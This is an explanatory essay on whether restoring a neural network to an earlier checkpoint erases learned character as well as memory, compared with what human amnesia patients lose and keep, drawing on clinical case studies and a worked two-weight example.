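# Why checkpoint rollback in neural networks differs from human amnesia

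## Memory, character and saved checkpoints

Amnesia is a loss of memory, usually through injury or illness. In a rollback, an engineer replaces the current state of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, with a copy saved earlier, called a checkpoint. Both take away part of a learner's past, so the comparison works up to a point, but it may fail to capture how each loss affects character.

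Suppose a man becomes more patient over a year of caring for his dying father, then loses his memory of that year to a head injury. He can no longer say who visited or what the doctors told him, but he may well remain as patient as he had become, since people with amnesia usually keep much of the character that the forgotten events helped to form. Now suppose a company spends a year training a conversational AI on exchanges with anxious and confused people, which makes its replies more patient. If the company then restores a checkpoint saved before that year, the network loses whatever it had learned about those exchanges, and it seems to lose the patience as well.

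Anyone who hopes to form an AI's character, as well as its skills, through a planned course of experience (an artificial upbringing) has reason to care whether the two cases differ in this way. Developers will want to know how much a rollback undoes if they find a fault in the upbringing, and what could destroy the result if they are pleased with it.

### Kinds of memory and kinds of amnesia

Long-term memory has several kinds, and amnesia does not damage them equally. Episodic memory is memory of particular events as things that happened to oneself. A woman who recalls her wedding this way remembers what happened, where and when, and has some sense of reliving it. *Mathematical modeling of human memory* describes this as a "mental journey in time". Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, words and concepts, regardless of when or where the person learned them. Most people know that Paris is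 the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* (2023) uses "remember" for episodes and "know" for facts.

Episodic and semantic memory are both declarative, meaning that a person can bring their contents to mind and report them. Procedural memory, by contrast, holds skills such as cycling or typing, which people learn through repeated practice and find hard to put into words. A cyclist can ride without remembering any lessons.

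The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory, but the distinction has since become less clear. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026) recounts that Tulving himself later treated episodic memory as a specialised subsystem within a broader semantic framework. Researchers agree that the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is important for episodic memory, but they dispute its role in semantic memory. *Hippocampal contributions to semantic memory retrieval* (2025) notes that studies of amnesic patients with damage in this region have found semantic memory anywhere from preserved to severely impaired. The common summary that amnesia removes episodic memory and leaves semantic memory intact is therefore only a rough guide.

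Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before an injury or illness. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories afterwards. The patient H.M. had both after surgeons removed part of each temporal lobe in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. According to *Remote Memory in Epilepsy*, his anterograde amnesia was severe, while his retrograde amnesia was moderate and affected recent memories more than distant ones. Infantile amnesia, the normal loss of memories of events from the first years of life, occurs without injury.

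Like retrograde amnesia, rollback removes what came last and leaves what came earlier. H.M.'s memory loss was gradually less severe for earlier periods of his life, whereas a rollback has an exact cutoff in training. Rollback also does not cause anything like anterograde amnesia, because a restored network can resume learning immediately. A language model in ordinary use is closer to that condition, because its weights no longer change from one conversation to the next.

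### Dispositions and character

A disposition is a stable tendency to feel, judge or act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Character is the set of dispositions that matter morally and socially, such as honesty or kindness. Unlike a memory, which one can check against the event it concerns, a disposition isn't tied to a particular date. To find out whether someone is honest, one watches what she does when lying would benefit her, rather than asking what she remembers about last summer.

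A disposition also differs from a belief about one's own character. General knowledge about oneself, called personal semantics, is part of semantic memory. A man may know that he is short-tempered, believe it wrongly, or lose the belief through illness and stay just as short-tempered. Similarly, a language model can write "I value honesty" and then give false answers, so its self-description is weak evidence of its dispositions.

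Of the standard kinds of memory, procedural memory is the most like character, because both form through repetition and work without recall of the occasions that formed them. But a skill is only an ability, and honesty also involves caring about the truth. An accomplished liar can have plenty of ability without caring about the truth, and the usual classification of memory has no obvious place for that kind of care.

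### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers, its weights. They determine how the network responds to any given input, and training consists in changing them. Each training step has three parts, as *GoCkpt* (2025) lays them out for language models. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the computer works out how the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall short of the target, would respond to a small change in each weight. The update then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is:

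θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(t)

Here t counts the steps, and θ(t) is the full list of weights at step t. The gradient g(t) is a list of the same length that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the change in each weight. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.48. Training repeats this update many times. In *SOLAR*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model, with about a billion weights, for 100,000 steps on 13.1 billion tokens, or fragments of words.

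Adding up the steps shows what kind of record the weights are. With a constant learning rate, the weights after T steps are:

θ(T) = θ(0) − η·[g(0) + g(1) + … + g(T−1)]

The finished network is the starting network plus the sum of all the updates. The sum does not record the updates separately, so nobody can tell from θ(T) what each example contributed. Subtracting one update would not undo one experience either, because every later gradient depended on weights that the update had helped to set. Restoring a saved copy avoids this difficulty because it brings back the earlier weights directly. The update rule also treats all weights alike, with no separate compartments for facts and tendencies, and the argument that rollback removes both starts from this.

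Developers mostly train language models with optimizers (update rules) from the Adam family. For each weight, these optimizers keep two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use both to calculate the next update. These averages are a record of recent training stored outside the weights.

### What a checkpoint holds

Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that training can resume after a machine fails. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, a language model trained on 16,000 processors for 54 days, with a failure every 2.8 hours. Engineers also use checkpoints to undo training itself, which is closer to undoing a person's upbringing. Sometimes the machines run properly but the learning goes wrong, and the loss suddenly jumps. These jumps are hard to predict or prevent, and Maurya and colleagues consider rollback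 followed by adjustments the most viable remedy.

Checkpoints vary in what they contain. *Saving and Loading Models*, part of the documentation for the widely used programming library PyTorch, gives an example of a general checkpoint that includes the weights, the optimizer state and the number of passes through the data. Resuming training exactly requires saving more. *CropCop* (2026), a plant-health classifier, was trained in sessions of limited length, so its developers also saved the state of the random-number generators, the step count and the position in the data to prevent an interruption from changing the experiment unnoticed.

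| Item | What it records | After a rollback to a full checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything that training has built into the network | Earlier values return |
| Optimizer state | Running averages of recent gradients | Earlier values return |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | How far training had got, and how large the next updates will be | Earlier values return |
| Random-number state | Which "random" choices come next, such as the shuffling of examples | Earlier values return |
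| Position in the data | Which examples come next | Earlier position returns |
| Conversation in progress | The text the model is currently working from | Unaffected |
| External memory files | Notes about users or tasks, stored outside the network | Unaffected, unless someone resets them separately |
| Logs | Records of what the network did | Unaffected |
| The world | What people did, learned or published because of the network | Unaffected |

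The optimizer state takes up most of the space in a checkpoint. For a model with 13 billion weights, Maurya and colleagues measured 148 gigabytes of optimizer state and 25 gigabytes of weights. The weights are enough to restore the network's behavior, but the optimizer state affects how the network learns next. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), training that resumes without it can show large spikes or noisy updates.

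Shang and colleagues tested the accuracy of their rollback by forcing the learning rate to eight times its proper value, which threw the training off course, and then restoring a checkpoint. The restored run followed the undisturbed one to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and drew identical training examples. This was an engineering check on small models, and it did not examine anything like character. But it does show that "as if it had never happened" can be almost literally true of what the checkpoint contains. Designers choose what a rollback covers, and Shang and colleagues deliberately excluded a second, smaller network that adjusts the learning rate during training, so that it would keep what it learned from the failure.

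The undone period is the stretch of training between the checkpoint and the rollback. In the opening example it lasts a year, and the items in the lower half of the table could preserve much of the information from that year. A restored network with access to its old memory files can read notes from a period that left no trace in its restored weights.

### What it has meant to raise an AI

The idea of educating a machine goes back at least to Alan Turing (1950), who proposed programming a child's mind and teaching it instead of programming an adult's. He traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that the initial state would need little mechanism, and compared the child's brain to a new notebook. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without assuming that the machine has feelings. Events shortly before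 a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events that lead up to a reward signal become more likely to. This is close to what engineers now call reinforcement learning. Turing noted that a pupil taught only this way receives no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher also needs a language.

Two of Turing's remarks are relevant to undoing a machine's education. He expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, even while able to predict some of its behaviour. He also wrote that learned processes never give completely certain results, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". But his aim was a machine that could hold its own in conversation against a human, and he said little about its character.

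In *Raising AI* (2014), Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett developed the comparison between AI systems and children. They distinguished a system's potential intelligence, the most it could achieve in its lifetime, from its realized intelligence, what it shows at a given moment. They defined raising a system as helping it realize as much of its potential as possible, as fast as possible. They listed nine ways for a tutor to help, including extra rewards, simplified tasks, demonstration, coaching and explanation, and tried seven of them on a simple learning program that had to cross a grid, solve a small sliding puzzle or do both. The methods shortened training in at least some cases, though Bieger and colleagues presented these tests as illustrations, not as an experimental study. They also noted that teaching a task in parts requires a learner that does not suffer from catastrophic forgetting,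 the loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on something new.

In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang discuss how experience could shape the character of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle a very wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee. They argue that any practical AGI will begin in a baby-like state, with few resources and no experience, so it will be relatively harmless when its teachers have most influence over it. Because its later behaviour will depend on experience as well as design, they conclude that its safety cannot be proved in advance and that a proper education is the best hope. They suggest guiding the system through moral stages and teaching it what to value. They also mention resetting, confinement and monitoring among existing proposals for keeping such a system under control. They acknowledge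 that any safety proposal made before an AGI exists to study rests on "weak conjecture", which would include their own.

Steven Byrnes doubts that education could do so much by itself. Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical system built on the learning principles of the human brain. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the hippocampus, learns from scratch within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. These drives act as a reward function, a rule that scores what happens and so trains the Learning Subsystem. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*,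 Byrnes argues that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives. If programmers give a brain-like AGI the wrong reward function, he expects it to end up indifferent to human welfare, even if a loving family raises it. He says nobody knows what the right reward function would be.

Not everyone accepts the division. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides as likely opponents of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* describes the fixed part of the brain as only "mostly genetically-hardwired", and Byrnes allows that some things outside the learning algorithms change with experience. The division still matters for rollback because, in a machine built on this plan, restoring the learned part to an earlier state would leave the drives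 unchanged, and they would begin to shape the learned part again as soon as learning resumed.

Nobody has yet raised an AI from a childlike beginning to a formed character in the way these proposals describe. The nearest evidence comes from language models, which developers first train to predict enormous quantities of human text and then train further to shape how they answer, including how honest or considerate the answers are. Byrnes warns against reasoning from such models to brain-like AGI, arguing that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation and are a profoundly different class of algorithm. His warning is a strong reason for caution about what goals a machine would develop, but it matters less for what a rollback does, because copying old numbers back works the same way whatever process produced them.

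There are three competing views of how rollback compares with amnesia. The first is that rollback removes memory and character together, because training stored both in the same weights after the checkpoint was saved. The second is that a network can forget an episode and keep the disposition it produced, as a person can, so the difference comes from the method of forgetting, not the kind of learner. The third is that rollback only partly undoes an upbringing, because some of what formed the character came before the checkpoint and some of what the upbringing produced lies outside the checkpoint.

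## What people with amnesia keep

The claim that amnesia spares character could mean three things. Suppose a man becomes more patient during a year spent nursing his dying father, then loses his memory of that year to a head injury. The claim could mean that he keeps older traits, such as the honesty he has had since boyhood. It could mean that he can form new dispositions without recalling their origin, such as trust in a nurse he cannot remember meeting. Or it could mean that he keeps the patience he gained during the year he has forgotten.

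Only the patience a person gained during the lost year corresponds to what a rollback removes, since a restored network keeps its earlier learning and can still learn more. Most clinical studies, however, concern old character or new learning. To study the lost year properly, researchers would have to measure a person's dispositions before the year began, at its end, and again after the injury. Because they cannot predict who will be injured, direct evidence is scarce, and much of the argument depends on findings about old character and new learning.

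### Character from before the injury

H.M. is the best-known example of someone who had a settled character but could form almost no new memories. Suzanne Corkin, a neuroscientist who studied him for more than four decades, describes him in her book *Permanent Present Tense* as good-humoured and altruistic, with firm moral standards. He often said he hoped researchers' findings about him would help other people, though he usually could not remember the researchers from one visit to the next. But Corkin first met him in 1962, nine years after his operation, so she could not compare his character before and after it. He had also kept many memories of his early life, so we can't learn from his case whether character survives the loss of memories from the years that formed it.

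D.A., a Canadian professional, lost more of his past. In 1993 he caught herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, which damaged the hippocampus on both sides and several neighbouring areas. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues report in *Memory as Social Glue* (2012) that his memory was poor for events from the 30 years before the illness. On a test of memory for events in his own life, he scored 7 out of 9 for childhood, 6 for early adulthood and 3 for recent years. They write that he retained a warm, sociable personality and uses his sense of humour to make up for his memory loss. "Retained" implies a comparison with the man his family knew before the illness, but nobody had formally measured his personality then.

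A person with amnesia can keep a disposition but have fewer chances to act on it. D.A. made only one new close friend in the two decades after his illness. Some kinds of kindness also depend on keeping up with other people's lives. Someone with amnesia may kindly ask after a friend's father and have to be reminded that he died last year.

More formal studies have asked patients to rate how well words such as "independent" or "friendly" describe them. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews the results. After a cardiac arrest starved his brain of oxygen, patient D.B. could not recall a single event from his life. His knowledge of facts was also impaired, though less severely. Yet his ratings of his own traits agreed with his daughter's ratings of him. When he rated his daughter,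 his ratings did not agree significantly with her ratings of herself.

D.B.'s ratings show that he knew what he was like when he took the test, but they don't show whether his character had changed since before his amnesia. A person can know himself accurately even after his personality has changed a lot. K.C., who lost all memory of personal events after a motorcycle accident, became a much quieter man. More than ten years later, his self-ratings matched his mother's description of his new personality rather than his old one.

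The value of these ratings as evidence depends on how patients produce them. D.B. may have had a stored summary of himself that the injury left intact. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest another possibility, which they call introspective computation. To decide whether he is independent, a patient imagines facing a problem, notices what he feels inclined to do, and answers accordingly. If so, an accurate rating is good evidence that he still has the inclination, since he has just consulted it. A rating based on a stored summary would be weaker evidence because the summary can go out of date. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, rated herself as she had been before her illness, while her daughter and her caregiver both said she now behaved differently.

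Juskenaite and colleagues propose separating the two explanations by testing people shortly after a personality change, before they have had time to learn about their new selves. As far as the researchers know, nobody has done this. For now, the best evidence on whether old character survives comes from people who knew the patients before and after. Their accounts are mostly informal, and most suggest that it does.

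### Learning to like and fear without remembering why

In a classic demonstration from the early twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked a woman with amnesia as he shook her hand. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was later reluctant to shake his hand, though she had no specific memory of the pinprick. This evidence is limited to one woman's wariness about a particular handshake after one painful event.

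Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio ran a more careful test in the early 1990s with a patient known as Boswell, whose amnesia was so severe that he could not learn to recognise anyone new. Over several days he repeatedly met three people. One was always pleasant and gave him what he asked for, another refused his requests and gave him tedious tasks, and the third was neutral. Tranel and Damasio then showed him photographs and asked whom he would go to for help. He chose the pleasant person about four times in five and almost never chose the unpleasant one, although he said he did not know any of them. Davidson and colleagues cite this work and Claparède's as evidence that people with amnesia can learn whether a new acquaintance tends to bring good or bad outcomes.

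Both patients acquired a disposition in the sense defined earlier, but a narrow one. Becoming more trusting in general would be closer to a change of character than liking one person who has been kind. Nobody tested whether a week of kindness made Boswell behave differently towards strangers.

Feelings can also outlast the memory of what caused them. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad and happy film clips on different days to patients with severe amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The study had five patients and five healthy participants, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. Everyone rated their feelings before the clips, straight afterwards and again later, and took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips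 ended.

The healthy participants remembered six to eight times as many details of the films as the patients did. Some patients remembered nothing, but all five still felt the emotion about half an hour after the films. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and stayed sad for well over half an hour, though she could not recall a single detail of them. The patients also stayed sad longer than the healthy participants. Feinstein suggested that this was because the patients did not know why they were sad and so could not deal with it, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

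Feinstein and colleagues measured a mood that lasted minutes, whereas character lasts for years. A mood might persist simply because the body takes time to calm down, without the person having learned anything. The result shows that a feeling can outlast the factual memory of what caused it, but it adds little to the case for lasting dispositions.

G.A. was left with dense amnesia at 19, when surgeons removing a cyst from his brain cut part of the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals from the hippocampus. His mother died shortly afterwards. He went to her funeral but did not remember it. At weekends he would arrive at his family home looking forward to seeing her, and his father would tell him again that she was dead. *Like a rolling stone* (Moore and Turnbull, 2022) describes 56 weekly sessions of psychotherapy with him over 18 months, starting about seven years after the operation.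 In early sessions, when his mother's death came up, he broke into a loud wail that lasted about a minute. By week 26 his crying was less intense. By week 48 he was upset but subdued, and he said that he still missed his mother but did not expect to see her as much. He also grew attached to the therapist and told him he liked coming.

This is closer to a lasting change in how a person feels and responds, but G.A. was only one patient, and his therapist, Moore, was also the one who judged his progress. Nobody knows how G.A. would have fared without the sessions. He also learned more facts than his diagnosis would suggest. Within weeks he was using Moore's name unprompted, and he remembered that Moore had played rugby. He may have slowly learned of his mother's death in the same way. If so, that knowledge helped ease his grief, along with the change in his feelings.

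H.C. provides the most striking evidence, though the study she took part in was about friendship, not character. She probably had too little oxygen at one week old, and she grew up with both hippocampi undersized and never developed normal episodic memory. She still had average intelligence, finished an ordinary high school and completed a year of college. When Davidson and colleagues studied her at 23, they found her agreeable, even-tempered and talkative. She was engaged to be married and had seven close relationships, about as many as other women her age.

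H.C. was good-tempered even though she never formed normal memories of her upbringing, which suggests that character can develop without recall of the events that shaped it. But her general knowledge was normal, so she could have known what her parents expected of her without remembering any occasion when they said so, and some of her good temper may have been inborn. Her case also differs from retrograde amnesia, in which people lose memories they had already formed.

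### Evidence about the lost period itself

The closest test of the lost year involved a student called W.J. A head injury left her unable to recall events from the previous six months, including her first semester at university, although she could remember some things from more than a year before. Five days after the injury, Juskenaite and colleagues asked her to rate her traits as they were at university and as they had been in high school. They tested her again three weeks later, when her memory had recovered. They report that her ratings of her university self while amnesic agreed with those she gave after recovery. The same ratings agreed only weakly with her ratings of herself in high school, so she was not just describing the earlier self she could still remember.

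W.J. therefore seems to have known what she was like during a period whose events she could not recall. If university had changed her, she still had some knowledge of the change. But the researchers tested her self-knowledge, not her conduct, and she could have answered from the facts she still knew about herself from those months. Her memories also came back within weeks. The injury had blocked her access to them without destroying them, so it would be odd if it had destroyed any disposition formed in the same months. A case of permanent memory loss would be a harder test of whether such dispositions survive.

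D.A.'s case offers rougher evidence about permanent loss. He fell ill at about 41, and his memory is poor for the 30 years before that, back to about age 11. If some of his warmth developed through his marriage and his work, it survived heavy damage to his memories of both. But nobody recorded when he became warm, and he may already have been warm as a young child.

### Infantile amnesia as a forgotten upbringing

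Infantile amnesia is the closest human parallel to a forgotten upbringing. Children start to form lasting memories of events at about age five, according to Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting*. Before then, a child has learned whom to run to when frightened, what happens when she hits someone, and whether adults come when she cries. As an adult, she will remember little or none of this. She won't remember learning her first language either, but she still speaks it, so some learning from those years clearly lasts, though it is harder to show that character does too.

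Young rats and mice also forget quickly, and they begin to form lasting memories in their fourth week. Jin and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which strong reminders brought back lost infant memories, as did artificial stimulation of the hippocampal cells that had been active when the animal first learned. Other studies suggest that early experiences an animal cannot recall still help its learning systems mature and change how it forms memories later, so forgotten events could help it learn better as an adult.

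Jin and colleagues studied the retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps adult animals store long-term memories. They gave 17-day-old mice five mild electric foot shocks in a chamber. Mice freeze when they return to a place they remember as dangerous. The young mice froze a day later, but after a week they froze much less than mice trained at an older age. Jin and colleagues had also modified the retrosplenial cells active during the shocks so that an injected drug would reactivate them.

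Switching the cells on after 7 days had no effect. Jin and colleagues waited 33 days with a separate group, by which time the mice were adults, and the drug then made them freeze strongly. The effect was larger in the original chamber than in a different one, and reactivating cells from two other brain regions did not produce it. Over the same weeks, the retrosplenial cells lost many of their dendritic spines, the small bumps through which nerve cells receive signals. The researchers think this pruning may help make the old memory reachable, though they could not tell which connections were lost.

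These results support the view that infant memories stay in the brain after the animal can no longer retrieve them. They are weaker evidence that dispositions survive, because freezing was both the test of memory and the disposition at issue. Without the drug, the mice that forgot the chamber also largely stopped fearing it, so in practice memory and disposition disappeared together, and only an intervention in the brain brought them back. A fear of one chamber is also much narrower than general timidity. The mice do differ from a network after a rollback, since something from the forgotten period remained in them for the drug to reactivate.

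Research on human infants faces a different difficulty. Parents usually give their children both their genes and their upbringing, so a kind adult with kind parents may have got that kindness from either. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by running a randomised trial. In the early 2000s, a team led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah enrolled 136 children aged between about 6 and 31 months who were living in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children. The team placed a randomly chosen half with foster families that the project trained and supported. The other half stayed in the usual care, although some later left the institutions too.

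At three and a half, about half of the children in the foster-care group were securely attached to their caregivers, meaning that they went to them for comfort and were able to settle. Fewer than a fifth of the other children were. When the children were about 12, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues examined callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings. These traits are the closest the project comes to character. Foster care made no significant difference across the whole group, but boys assigned to it showed fewer of these traits than boys who were not. How caregivers responded when a boy was distressed seemed to account for much of the difference.

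The boys' results are a good reason to think that early care shapes moral character. The trial is a less clear test of whether forgotten care does so, because most of the children who went to foster families stayed with them well past infancy. By 12, a boy could remember years of good care, and those years may have produced the results. The age at which children moved provides some evidence for an effect of forgotten care. Those who left the institutions before they were about two were more likely to become securely attached than those who left later, and none of the children would remember the months that separated the two groups. But the team had not randomly assigned children to earlier or later placement. Severe neglect may also hold back the development of the whole brain, which is different from teaching a child a particular disposition.

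Infantile amnesia is also gentler than a rollback because the child forgets gradually, while still living with and learning from the same people. A girl may forget how her father comforted her at two, but he probably still comforts her at six. She has kept using what she learned at two, and later learning has built on it. A rollback would remove that later learning as well.

### Patients who did change

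K.C. is a possible counterexample to the claim that amnesia leaves character alone, but his case can't establish that losing his memories changed him. Before his accident in 1981 he was extroverted and loved thrills. Davidson and colleagues describe him afterwards as polite, friendly, rather tranquil and reserved, and say he seldom started a conversation. But the accident destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides, and also damaged his thalamus and his amygdala, which is important for fear and other emotions. Any of this damage could have made him quieter.

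The evidence in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) is harder to explain away. The five patients were men whose immune systems had attacked the brain, leaving damage that seemed confined to the hippocampus. Scans found no consistent tissue loss elsewhere. McCormick and colleagues gave the patients and 11 healthy men 50 short scenarios, each ending with a question about what they would do.

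| Type of scenario | Example of what a "yes" means | Patients answering "yes" | Healthy men answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral issue | Steering a harvester towards the larger crop | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | Keeping the cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low conflict | Leaving an injured hiker by the road to protect the car seats | 0.0% | 2.7% |
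| Personal, high conflict | Shooting a dying crewman so that the others have enough oxygen | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The groups differed significantly only on the last type, in which harming one person would usually save several. The healthy men mostly felt horror, pictured the scene, and then weighed the lives they could save. The patients tended not to picture these scenes in particular detail and said they went by gut feeling. Their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal based on sweating, was also higher than the healthy men's for every type of scenario.

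McCormick and colleagues connect the change to the patients' difficulty in imagining scenes and their consequences, which let the emotional reaction dominate. On that account, the men had lost an ability they used to think through hard cases but had not forgotten any moral lessons. Amnesia can therefore alter moral judgment, and perhaps conduct, even when the underlying values survive. The men became less willing to kill, and none of them would abandon the hiker.

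Close relatives of the five men also rated their personalities before the illness and now. On scales where the largest possible change was 6 points, average ratings rose by 2.4 for becoming easily overwhelmed, 2.0 for dependence on others, and 1.8 each for lack of initiative and social withdrawal. This is the most systematic before-and-after evidence on personality in this group of cases, and it does not fit the idea that amnesia leaves people exactly as they were. However, some of the changes may result from living with a poor memory. McCormick and colleagues point out that a man may seem to lack initiative because he can't remember what he meant to do. The relatives were also rating the earlier personality from memory, and there were only five patients.

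S.G., an Italian painter, was 43 when his heart stopped in 2010 and he lost consciousness. Afterwards he could not recall a single event from his life. He soon relearned that he was married with two daughters, but almost none of his memories of events came back, and he described himself as "a new me". He still knew the rules of basketball, his lifelong passion, but he talked about them as though the game had nothing to do with him.

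Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, asked S.G. how well various traits described him and how sure he was. His trait ratings were similar to those of healthy men, but he was less certain of his present traits, averaging 2.50 on a four-point scale against their 3.12. Most people remember a word like "shy" better if they have just considered whether it applies to them than if they have considered whether it applies to someone else. S.G. did not show this advantage, although the healthy men clearly did, as did two other patients with brain damage who still had their old memories.

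The uncertainty is hard to interpret, because one of those two comparison patients was also unusually unsure of his traits. A person can also be unsure whether they are kind without being any less kind. The loss of interest in basketball is the more serious finding, because caring about something is a disposition, and this one seems to have faded in S.G. along with the related memories.

S.G. had also lost tissue in several parts of the brain, including the thalamus, so the missing memories may not be the whole cause. But other evidence suggests that memories help support people's views of themselves. Stendardi and colleagues describe an experiment in which young adults rated themselves as more empathetic after being reminded of times when they had shown empathy. The effect was weaker in older adults and in patients with temporal lobe damage. Stendardi and colleagues also cite work by Stanley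 Klein and colleagues, who found that people recall particular episodes when they are unsure whether they have a trait, and otherwise rely on a general summary.

### Dementia that changes character first

Memory and character must depend on partly different systems in the brain, because damage can mainly affect either one, depending on where it occurs. Amnesia alone would not show this, since character might simply withstand moderate damage better than memory does. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia is evidence against that explanation. The frontal and temporal lobes waste away, and conduct usually changes early. A considerate woman may become tactless, stop caring when her husband is upset, or start to shoplift. Her memory of events is often still fairly good at that stage, although some patients do have serious memory problems.

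Injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, are further evidence of this. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became famous for a change of personality after an iron rod went through the front of his brain in 1848. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) note in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* that two weeks after the accident, Gage recognised his mother and uncle and remembered several recent visitors. By contrast, two weeks after his operation, H.M. clearly could no longer form lasting memories of events.

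Families seem to distinguish a loss of memory from a loss of character. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or a disease of the motor nerves whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Moral change was a much better predictor than memory loss of the sense that the person had gone, and relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest disruption. These findings concern only how people judge identity.

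Memory and character are only partly separate, as the hippocampal patients' moral judgments show. Old character usually survives when the damage is mostly limited to the memory system, although a person may become more anxious, more dependent or less able to think through a hard choice. People with amnesia can also form new likes, fears and attachments. Whether they keep what they became during the forgotten period has to be inferred. There is no obvious reason a hippocampal injury would affect dispositions according to when they formed, so a man who keeps his lifelong honesty and can learn to trust a new nurse should also keep the patience he gained last year. But a recent disposition may still depend on the memories behind it. After only one year, he may be patient partly because he thinks of his father, so losing that memory could make him less patient.

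## The view that rollback removes memory and character together

Doctors can only infer whether a man who has forgotten last year keeps the patience he gained in it. With a restored network, the answer follows from four premises:

1. A network's response to an input depends on its weights and on its fixed design, which training does not change.
2. A learned disposition is a pattern that training has produced in those responses, so it depends on the weights.
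3. A rollback returns every weight to its value at the checkpoint.
4. Engineers saved the checkpoint before the undone period began, so none of those values depends on what happened in that period.

Therefore, nothing the network learned in the undone period can affect its behaviour through its weights. This applies to a customer's name and also to the patience it developed over a year of dealing with frightened customers. Notes, logs and people can still carry information from that period back to the network.

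Suppose the company trains two copies of the same checkpoint for a year, one on kind exchanges and the other on cruel ones, and the copies end up treating customers very differently. If the company then rolls both back, their weights become identical again. Now suppose identical twins spend a year apart, one nursing their father and the other collecting debts for a gang, and each loses the memory of that year to a head injury. We would have little reason to expect the twins to be alike afterward.

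Amnesia mainly affects certain kinds of memory, whereas rollback removes everything learned after the checkpoint. Suppose a woman spends a summer abroad, where she learns to swim, picks up some Portuguese and quarrels with her brother. If she later develops amnesia for that summer, she will forget the quarrel but can probably still swim, and she may or may not remember the Portuguese. A network that learned three comparable things after its checkpoint would lose all of them when rolled back.

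### An example with two weights

A very small network shows how one experience can produce both a memory and a disposition. It has a single unit, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let y stand for how patient the reply is. The first input, x₁, is 1 when a customer mentions a passport lost in Oslo, which happens in only one episode. The second, x₂, is 1 when the customer is frightened, as many later customers will be. Both weights start at 0, and the engineers save a checkpoint.

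In the episode, a frightened customer has lost a passport in Oslo, so the input is (1, 1). The target t is 1, a patient reply, but the unit's output y is 0. The loss is ½(y − t)² = 0.5. The gradient for each weight is (y − t) times that weight's input, which is −1 for both. With a learning rate of 0.25, each weight becomes 0 − 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25.

To test recall, the engineers present the cue without the fear, (1, 0), and the output is 0.25. To test the disposition, they present a frightened customer who has not lost a passport, (0, 1), and the output is again 0.25. Both outputs were 0 before the episode.

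If the engineers restore the checkpoint, the weights return to (0, 0) and both outputs fall to 0. If they set only the cue weight to zero, the weights are (0, 0.25). The cue then has no effect, but the unit responds to a frightened customer just as it did before the edit. This resembles the case of the man who can't say who visited his father but is still patient.

There are four possible combinations of episode and disposition, and each has its own pair of weights:

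| Episode | Disposition | Weights | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | (0.25, 0.25) | A nurse remembers her first year on the ward and still has the patience she learned there |
| Lost | Kept | (0, 0.25) | Boswell could not recognise anyone new, but he chose the person who had been kind to him as the one to ask for help |
| Kept | Lost | (0.25, 0) | A woman with early frontotemporal dementia remembers raising her children but no longer cares when they are upset |
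| Lost | Lost | (0, 0) | A company restores a checkpoint from before its network's year with frightened customers |

For anything learned entirely in the undone period, a full rollback always gives the last row. The effects of brain damage vary more.

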